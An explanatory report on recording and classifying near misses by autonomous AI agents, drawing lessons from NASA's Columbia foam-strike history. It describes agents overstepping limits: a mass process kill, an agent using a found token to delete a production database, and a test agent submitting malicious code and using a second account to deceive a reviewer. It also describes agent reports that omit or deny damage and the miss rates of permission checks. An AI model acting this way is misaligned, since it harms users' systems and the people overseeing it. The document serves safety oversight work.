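# Near-miss reporting and anomaly classification for autonomous AI agents

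## Background on near misses, anomalies and AI agents

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines and hospitals have collected reports of near misses for decades, on the view that near misses and accidents often have the same causes. Organisations that run AI agents can now do the same. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands), a browser or an account.

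Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company, which develops the Claude models. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run software. It also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. An automated permission check flagged the commands before they ran. The jobs survived, and Claude either found a safer route or asked the user how to proceed.

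The operator's next step is less obvious. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does, whether or not it built the model. It could do nothing, since the check worked. It could add the event to a tally. Or it could find out why the agent chose a mass kill, how often other sessions have come close to running the same command, and what else, if anything, would have stopped the command if the check had missed it. The check does miss some dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%) that Anthropic tried in a controlled study.

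### The terms

An anomaly is any departure from what the operator intended or expected, harmful or not. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the word almost as broadly for commercial spaceflight, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024), which compares several agencies' terms. A near miss is an anomaly that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a correction or luck. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a boundary the operator had set. The mass kill at Anthropic was an anomaly and a near miss, and the check kept it from becoming an incident.

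In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts that the agent was working on a task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups on that volume. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the programming interface of Railway, the hosting provider, which did not ask for confirmation. Railway later recovered the data, but the event was still an incident because the agent had left its test environment and deleted a live database.

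Both agents issued a destructive command, but only one met a barrier. A barrier is anything that can keep an agent's action from causing harm, such as a permission check, a human reviewer or a backup that the agent cannot reach. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions of production databases, at SaaStr in July 2025 and at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it (at SaaStr the founder had declared a code freeze), and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

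Human review can be a weaker barrier than a system diagram suggests. In Anthropic's study, paid testers saw the same 1,053 dangerous commands in ordinary approval prompts and refused 13.6% of them. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so engineers at work may do better, though the study cannot show how much better.

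Organizations define "incident" differently, which matters when an operator compares its records with anyone else's. NASA uses the word for both mishaps and close calls, its term for near misses. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reserve it for events that cause harm, directly or indirectly. Anthropic listed the mass kill among "incidents" that its check had prevented.

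NASA judges a close call by what could have happened. An event that causes an injury needing no more than first aid, or damage under $20,000, qualifies if it could, on a worst-case estimate, have caused a mishap. These criteria come from version D of NASA's rule. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) announced that version D would expire that July and that version E was nearly ready. By NASA's test, the mass kill at Anthropic would be ranked by the training work at stake on hundreds of GPUs, although it did no actual damage.

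A disposition is the recorded decision that closes the review of an anomaly: fixed, explained, accepted for a stated time, or left open. Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion shows why one event may need several dispositions. Deletions through Railway's programming interface used to take effect at once, while customers who used the website had 48 hours to undo them. Railway then gave the interface the same 48 hours, ITPro reports, so that hazard can be recorded as fixed. The access token, which could do far more than its task required, and the agent's habit of guessing need their own dispositions. In its account afterwards, the agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

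### How an agent run works

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. The model only produces text. A run begins when the harness sends the model the standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or fetch a page. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads on its next turn. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

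Kaya and colleagues built a very simple agent for their experiments. It had three tools, for running a database statement, listing the database's contents and reporting back, and was limited to 15 turns and ten minutes.

Because the harness acts on the model's text, a wrong guess by the model can lead to a deleted database table. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this action amplification. The harness can also be at fault. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a software agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages.

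The trajectory is the full record of one run, including instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The difference matters to anyone who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which it did damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports it did write missed or denied the change. The models were small, and the researchers made this count after their planned analysis, so the percentages may not carry over to larger agents, but there is still reason to compare those agents' reports with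 the tool calls and the database.

A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads trajectories and flags suspect ones. It is also a barrier if it reads them while the agent works and can hold back an action, as the check that caught the mass kill did, but a monitor that reads them the next morning can only report what it finds.

### Learning from events that did no harm

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. Another airline knew of a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots. Two years later the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of close calls from pilots, cabin crew and controllers.

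Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation that learns only from accidents has few cases to study, and each involves serious harm. The events that precede accidents are more common, and people can study them before anyone is hurt. NASA (2000) therefore required its staff to report and investigate close calls, to find and fix the root causes before the events happened again.

Agents show the same kind of precursor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour in which an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table and gave their agents restricted permissions. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, came across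 the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. An operator that finds such searches in its logs can restrict its tokens' permissions before an agent finds a token that gives access to the live database.

Anthropic's log also includes attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic does not say what stopped them. A useful record would include this, because an operator has more to fix if chance stopped the attempt than if a barrier did.

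Learning from near misses depends on the harmless events sharing causes with the harmful ones. An operator who studied a thousand blocked attempts to delete scratch files would learn little about how an agent might leak customer data.

When near misses recur without disaster, people can also come to accept the underlying problem as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a joint in a booster rocket failed and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in such joints on earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, yet each time engineers examined it and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again, until they came to expect it. On Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule for this to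 happen, because people accept a repeated departure from a standard in small steps that each look reasonable. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a similar history with foam debris. Kasneci and Kasneci suspect something similar in deployed AI systems, whose failures look enough like ordinary work that users and organisations overlook them, but theirs is a perspective paper and does not measure how often this happens.

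### How agents differ from pilots and nurses

An agent's harness can log every instruction, tool call and result, whether or not anyone notices a problem at the time. This makes near-miss reporting much less dependent on memory and candour than it is in aviation, where a near miss usually enters a database because the pilot or a witness decides to report it. Someone still has to read the log, and people outside the operator seldom can. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

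Agents also run in very large numbers, for hours at a time and side by side. At that scale, human review of each command becomes the bottleneck (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that the permission check refused. At that rate, an operator with a thousand sessions a day would have a hundred to investigate. Anthropic takes the Gusto figure as evidence that the check works, and it may be right, but false alarms could account for much of the figure. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If errors at that rate fell independently, a session of 25 calls would have nearly a one in ten chance of a false alarm. Someone would have to read the sessions with refusals to find out how many near misses they contain.

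Sessions that run the same model and scaffold can share a flaw, as aircraft of the same type can, so a near miss in one session is evidence about all of them. A mistake by one tired nurse or one flight crew is much weaker evidence about the others. Ezell and colleagues use the term "system factors" for the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffold, and note that a problem there can cause entire classes of incidents. An operator can repair every session at once, but a faulty update can also affect every session at once. Their example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote afterwards that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have caused this behaviour in combination.

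### The work in order

For an event like the mass kill at Anthropic, the operator's task runs as follows.

1. Choose what to record. Staff need a rule, written beforehand, that settles whether a blocked mass kill counts and whether a blocked deletion of one scratch file does.
2. Capture it. The operator keeps the trajectory, searches its logs for similar runs, and gives engineers a way to report what the logs miss.
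3. Classify it, by how much harm it could have done and by whether anyone understands the cause.
4. Track repeats, including small ones that no single team would think worth raising.
5. Escalate, which means passing the event to someone with the authority to stop or change the operation.
6. Share it with the model's developer and with other operators whose agents may have the same flaw.
7. Check, some months later, that the promised change took place and that the disposition still holds.

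## How NASA came to file foam strikes as acceptable before Columbia

Before it lost Columbia, NASA already filmed launches, counted the damage after landing, classified what it found and assigned engineers to follow up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the classification went wrong. Over two decades, NASA went from treating strikes by insulating foam as a breach of the shuttle's design requirements to treating them as damage to repair between flights. On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after liftoff, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

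### A requirement that no flight met

The crew flew in the orbiter, a winged craft attached at launch to two boosters and a large external tank. NASA covered the tank in foam because the liquid oxygen and hydrogen inside were cold enough to form thick ice on a bare surface, and falling ice could have damaged the orbiter. But the foam also came off, in pieces from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase. Some of the largest came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near where the orbiter's nose joined the tank.

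Under the design requirements, nothing was to come off the tank's critical zone on the launch pad or during ascent, except material that heat normally wears away. Engineers designed the orbiter's heat shield on the same assumption. Its tiles, and the reinforced carbon-carbon panels along the front edges of the wings, had to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds (a foot-pound is the energy needed to lift one pound by one foot). The block of foam that engineers later modelled for Columbia's strike would have carried more than 10,000 foot-pounds at the density and speed they used, so even a glancing blow would have far exceeded the limit.

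Columbia's first flight, in April 1981, broke the requirement. Technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch had they known how much debris the tank would shed. But the shuttle landed safely. Debris hit the orbiter on every later flight as well, leaving an average of 143 gouges in the tiles per flight.

### From breach to maintenance

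NASA had several labels for problems like foam strikes. The definitions below follow the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's, with examples of how NASA applied each label to debris.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | A problem that a named NASA organisation must resolve, or prove harmless to crew and vehicle, before the next launch | The bipod foam losses of 1983, 1990 and June 1992 |
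| In-family | A reportable problem that NASA has experienced before, analysed and understood; the programme can also approve a repeated departure from limits as in-family | Foam losses on two flights in 1993 |
| Out-of-family | Performance outside the expected range, or not experienced before | Tile damage in 1997; at first, the strike on Columbia |
| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that NASA cannot completely eliminate, arising from circumstances unlikely to recur | The June 1992 loss, according to the Integration Office at Johnson Space Center |
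| Not a safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood threat that poses no danger to crew or vehicle | The same June 1992 loss, according to the tank project at Marshall Space Flight Center |

In June 1992, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches broke off the bipod ramp, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices had each opened an anomaly for the event. One closed its anomaly as an "accepted risk", which meant the foam loss was a danger, and the other as "not a safety-of-flight issue", which meant it wasn't. Neither label was justified, because foam had been coming off since 1981 and was likely to do so again, and engineers were still guessing at the cause.

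NASA's way of closing foam anomalies dated back to the first known loss of bipod foam, on a Challenger flight in June 1983. NASA declared an in-flight anomaly, and managers closed it at the next flight's readiness review because technicians had repaired the orbiter. The review documents did not mention any correction to the foam. After another loss in January 1990, engineers poked vent holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was pushing it off. At the next readiness review, NASA for the first time called foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning work for the technicians who prepare an orbiter to fly again.

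A much closer call came in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks on Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later told investigators that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through the orbiter's skin. NASA closed the anomaly because it was already changing the nose-cap material. Its own investigators had recommended that the programme look for ways to eliminate debris at the source or limit the damage.

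By 1997 NASA was judging damage mainly against earlier damage. Columbia launched on mission STS-87 that November and came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers compared the count with 71 similar flights, called it out-of-family and spent nine missions trying thinner foam and more vent holes. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the Board, that was simply the level of earlier flights, all of which had violated the requirement. The labels in-family and out-of-family compare an event with past experience, so if past flights violated a requirement, a similar violation counts as in-family.

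### The foam loss on STS-112

Thirty-three seconds after Atlantis launched on mission STS-112 on 7 October 2002, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch corner of the left bipod foam ramp broke off. It struck the ring that joined a booster to the tank and tore a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the insulation. This was a near miss because a piece from the same place could have hit the wing.

The Intercenter Photo Working Group, the engineers who reviewed launch film, recommended that NASA declare an in-flight anomaly, as it had for every earlier bipod foam loss it had noticed. The managers on the Program Requirements Control Board, which ruled on such matters, decided against it. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a correction.

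Because NASA labeled the foam loss an "action" rather than an in-flight anomaly, it did not have to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The action was due on 5 December, after the scheduled 10 November launch of the next mission, STS-113. NASA then postponed the due date until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's last mission, so both missions could fly before anyone had to explain why the foam had come off.

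On 31 October, managers met to review whether STS-113 was ready to fly. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for launching. His slides made these arguments:

- The design of the ramp and the process for making it had not changed over many flights.
- Experienced workers had applied the foam, using validated processes.
- Foam had not yet caused safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights.
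- Foam was no more and no less likely to come off the ramp than on previous flights.

He concluded that the tank was safe to fly "with no new concerns (and no added risk)". His claim that the ramp's design had not changed was false. He also cited skilled workmanship, but it had not prevented the earlier foam losses. He argued that the probability of foam loss was unchanged, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that this meant a loss was just as likely as before.

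NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. It counted losses over 61 flights, which excluded three known earlier losses. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, though no one had ever seen the right one shed foam. The Board later found seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was nearly one in five. Two of the seven were discovered only after the accident, but even the four that NASA knew about in October 2002 give a rate near 6%.

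Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, challenged the wording at the review. The participants agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and managers signed the certificate to fly. Nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard report that supported the decision. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis after a design change but not after an anomaly. STS-113 lifted off on 23 November, as CBS News reported. It launched at night, and no camera showed whether foam came off.

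Managers were also under schedule pressure. STS-113 was to bring home a space station crew nearing a 180-day limit in orbit. NASA headquarters wanted a station module called Node 2 launched on 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded only that this pressure may have influenced how managers handled the foam.

When managers reviewed STS-107 for launch, their documents did not discuss the unresolved foam loss. The programme's rules required a discussion of open in-flight anomalies, but the foam loss was classified only as an action.

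### The strike on Columbia

The film reviewers spotted the strike the day after launch. It was larger than any they had seen, and they had no clear view of the damage. United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, initially classified it as out-of-family, and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team.

That label soon weakened. A log entry on 20 January compared the size of the debris with that of the piece from STS-112, and an entry the next day listed earlier bipod losses alongside it. These comparisons made the event look familiar, though the earlier piece had hit a booster and this one had hit a wing. By 22 January, a safety manager at Johnson Space Center said someone had told him the strike was "in-family". The decision to launch STS-113 weakened the label further. Anyone who now argued that foam threatened the orbiter would be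 contradicting a formal review that many of the same managers had attended less than three months before.

Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. The Board counted three requests:

1. On 17 January, Bob Page, who chaired the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
2. On 21 January, Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, on behalf of employees on the Debris Assessment Team.
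3. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed his engineering manager: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, and on 22 January the military began looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. A contractor manager told one of the Debris Assessment Team's co-chairs that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". The engineers therefore had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they wanted for assessing it.

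Without images, the team fell back on calculation. Boeing engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate how deep the debris had gone into the tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the foam, and ρ_P is its density. V is the speed at right angles to the foam, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant came from tests with projectiles of no more than 3 cubic inches. The engineers entered a piece of about 1,200 cubic inches, and the formula gave a depth greater than the tile's thickness. They discounted it because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for a denser layer at the base of each tile.

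The engineers handled the carbon-carbon panels in a similar way. A related formula, based on tests with ice, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. One scenario for the debris's path had it hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive impacts at up to that angle. Some were uncomfortable with the judgement, but nobody analysed the panels further.

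On 24 January, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised the work for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no safety-of-flight issue. Ham asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" The official minutes left out the exchange. On 23 January, a flight director had emailed the crew that the same thing had happened on several other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

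NASA had another chance to get pictures on 29 January, when two headquarters officials discussed a Defense Department offer to take them. Managers had already concluded that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue, so William Readdy, who was in charge of space flight, agreed to accept the offer only at low priority, and none were taken.

### What "in-family" left out

NASA defined an "in-family" problem as one that engineers had experienced, analysed and understood. Foam loss met only the first condition. NASA still treated it as in-family because it had happened before without disaster, and did not require engineers to know its cause or how much damage it could do. The definition made this easier because it also let managers approve a repeated departure from limits as in-family.

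Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off on almost all flights. Tests after the accident ruled out two of the mechanisms NASA had suspected most, and investigators found hidden defects when they cut open unflown bipod ramps.

NASA had also not determined the most damage a foam strike could do. Nobody had tested the tiles against large pieces of foam because engineers did not believe such pieces could hit the orbiter, even though the bipod ramp had been shedding them since 1983.

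The safe landings were weaker evidence than they looked. Smelser's slide cited 112 flights, but only flights that lost bipod foam could show what happens when it hits a wing. NASA knew of four such flights by then, and all four orbiters had returned safely. If each loss had carried a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, all four would still have returned one time in sixteen. The real chance was surely lower, but those four flights could not establish that. The pieces of foam also differed in size, speed and point of impact.

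After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised NASA for treating earlier flights with damaged seals as proof that the seals were safe. "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred," he wrote. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later made a similar criticism, listing "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the organisational causes of the Columbia accident. An operator could make the same mistake by closing an agent's anomaly as "known behaviour".

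### Near misses and the sense of safety

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that managers count these events as successes and so feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the calculated statistical risk. A manager could accept that the odds of foam loss had not changed, as Smelser's slide put it, and still feel more comfortable after each landing.

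Dillon and Tinsley tested the idea with decisions made on a computer. In the second experiment, they gave participants data about failures, followed by a paragraph about near misses. They left that paragraph out for a comparison group. If the groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their choices would come from knowing about the near misses.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the question to natural and man-made disasters, including hurricanes. Their main finding, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, is that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions. Near misses can also lead people to act, and Tinsley and colleagues set out to explain when. They use the differences between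 types of near miss to advise on how to communicate risk.

The 1988 damage to Atlantis could support either response, because it is accurate to say both that the orbiter landed safely and that the tile came off where there happened to be a metal plate. A record that contains only the first statement makes the error found in the experiments more likely. However, the experiments had individuals make choices on a screen, which is very different from a readiness review, where engineers can argue and the crew's lives are at stake.

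BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of NASA's records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. The study found that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, and less likely to pass them off as successes, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this does not prove that the leaders' emphasis was the cause.

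### Hindsight and the rules

Warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. Shuttle managers dealt with many hazards, and foam had hit orbiters for more than twenty years without destroying one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board sometimes relies on hindsight, as when it calls the strikes of 1988 and October 2002 strong signals "in retrospect". The Debris Assessment Team concluded that the strike on Columbia was not a safety-of-flight issue, and Rocha, who had pushed hardest for images, accepted its analysis.

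But people raised doubts before the accident. The film reviewers had asked for the stricter label in October. During Columbia's flight, Ham reread the STS-113 argument and wrote to Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is." She asked Austin whether NASA could say that lost foam would never endanger the orbiter, and his reply began with "NO". Even Calvin Schomburg, the tile expert whose reassurance managers relied on, wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin and destroy the vehicle, though he did not expect it this time. These messages show that the question was open, not that anyone should have predicted the accident. Requiring an answer before the next launch took no hindsight, because NASA's rule for in-flight anomalies already required one.

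A different defence follows from Diane Vaughan's work on Challenger. She found that people had normalised a danger while following the rules, and much of the Columbia record fits that finding. Managers held the required readiness review and signed the certificate. The rules let them leave the STS-112 foam out of the review for STS-107. During the flight, managers asked who had a formal requirement for images, and a NASA liaison officer later asked the military to ensure that future requests went through official channels.

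Not everyone followed the rules, however. The Board found that NASA had never met its own debris requirements. Ham's team met five times in 16 days, although the rules called for daily meetings, and nobody gave the Debris Assessment Team the formal status that procedures prescribed for an out-of-family event. Vaughan's point still holds in a narrower form. Classifying the STS-112 foam loss as an action went against past practice, but after that people could follow the rules without ever having to discuss it. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the rules for an action would have found little wrong.

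### What NASA changed

After the accident, the control board declared Columbia's foam loss an in-flight anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that the Mission Management Team train for emergencies in which the facts were uncertain and the crew or shuttle might be lost. It also recommended that NASA make pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that engineers would no longer have to prove they needed them.

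According to btw.media, NASA later restructured how the Mission Management Team worked and created independent engineering capacity. An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. NASA's own leadership still decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, according to a statement published by SpaceRef.

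Under the worst-case test in NASA's later rule for close calls, the STS-112 foam strike would be rated mainly on the damage it could have done to a wing, and much less on the gouge it left in a booster's insulation. But a manager who believed that foam could not harm the orbiter would still have rated the strike low, because the test depends on an estimate of the possible damage.

NASA also removed the foam ramps from the bipod, according to the Return to Flight Task Group. On the next mission, flown by Discovery in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank, which the ET Tiger Team (2005) identified as the PAL ramp. NASA stopped flights again to redesign that ramp. A critique of the return to flight, published by SpaceRef, argued that NASA should have worked out the physics of foam loss before committing to a launch date.

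## Deciding which agent events to record

NASA recorded shuttle foam strikes but misjudged them. An operator of AI agents must first decide which events deserve their own record, because its harness can log every tool call but its staff can investigate only a few. That decision depends mainly on what stopped the harm and whether the operator had planned for it to do so.

### The July 2026 runs at the AI Security Institute

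The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models, including their skill at cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test covered seven models and two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

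In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had removed safeguards and, in some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

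That agent, running on Mythos 5, mistook an open-source project called myNetwork for a way into its target. It submitted malicious code to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and created a second account to vouch for the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, raised the alarm, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The agent's two accounts argued with Demir until he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in his own sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change and closed the request. Running the code carried some risk, because the agent briefly had access to the tester's sandbox, according to a diagram in AISI's technical report described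 by Willison (2026).

AISI had not planned on Demir. Its own security team noticed the activity only when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

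The agents had no specific instruction to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use to downloads, so an operator that recorded only breaches of written instructions could have left all of this out.

### Where the definitions disagree

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, so the agencies use the terms "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

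According to the definition reported in National Law Review (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so the definition covers the AISI runs. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident, but where one was imminent or the risk of one was reasonably foreseeable. Neither definition requires harm.

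The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's term for events or circumstances that could plausibly result in such an incident is "AI hazard". Hazards include near misses, but also circumstances in which nothing has happened yet.

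Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, so a near miss is one kind of incident. They use "issue" for a system flaw that has not yet led to such an event. They present this as a working definition and do not claim that an organisation could apply it as it stands.

Read plainly, the three schemes sort the same events as follows.

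| Event | NIST, NSA and CISA | OECD | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent submits malicious code to a real project, uninstructed, and a person refuses it | Control incident | Hazard | Incident (near miss) |
| An agent leaves its test environment and deletes a customer database | Control incident | Incident | Incident (harm event) |
| Hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to leak customer records | Outside the definition | Incident | Outside the scope of their study |
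| An agent holds a powerful access token that it does not need and has never used | Neither term applies | Hazard | Issue |

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how an incident was defined. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, while his own tally is over 80.

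The official terms may also change. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering splitting its general guidance on incident response into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If an operator records the facts (what the agent did, which boundary it crossed, what harm followed and what prevented further harm) and bases the label on them, it can relabel old records under a new definition without investigating the events again.

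### Actions caused by an attacker

The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. It also excludes actions by a backdoored model, which someone has trained to misbehave on a secret signal.

The reason for the exclusion is that an agent that obeys an attacker may need a different fix from one that goes beyond its task unprompted, even if both leak the same file. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes a similar point about investigations.

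The operator may not know the cause of an event when it opens the record. An article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, argues that an agent's intent is often unknown at the time. Investigators instead have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust sells products that manage identities, but the argument holds whether or not an operator uses them.

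One of the AISI agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found the instructions and used them. The published definition is unclear on whether another of the operator's own agents can count as an adversarial source, so these later agents could be classified either as acting uninstructed or as directed by such a source. An operator should record attacker-caused actions like any others and fill in the cause once it is known.

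### What counts as a planned barrier

An operator has planned on a barrier if it can name the barrier in advance, has tested it against the relevant kind of action, and knows roughly how often it fails. Demir's suspicion meets none of these conditions, and neither does Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data, at least from PocketOS's point of view. Anthropic's permission check meets all three, since the company had measured how many dangerous commands the check missed.

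An operator still needs to estimate the worst harm an event could have caused, as NASA requires for close calls. Asking what stopped the harm adds a fact, which optimism is less likely to distort than an estimate. For the foam that hit a booster on STS-112, the answer would have been the direction it happened to fall. This test adapts ideas from other industries and has no track record with agents yet.

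### An action that a safeguard blocked

Blocked actions show how often agents attempt something dangerous, but they are easy to dismiss because the safeguard worked. The safeguard won't catch every attempt. In Anthropic's controlled study, the check missed about one dangerous command for every eight it blocked. If an operator's agents issued similar commands and the log showed 80 blocked deletions, about ten others would probably have gone through.

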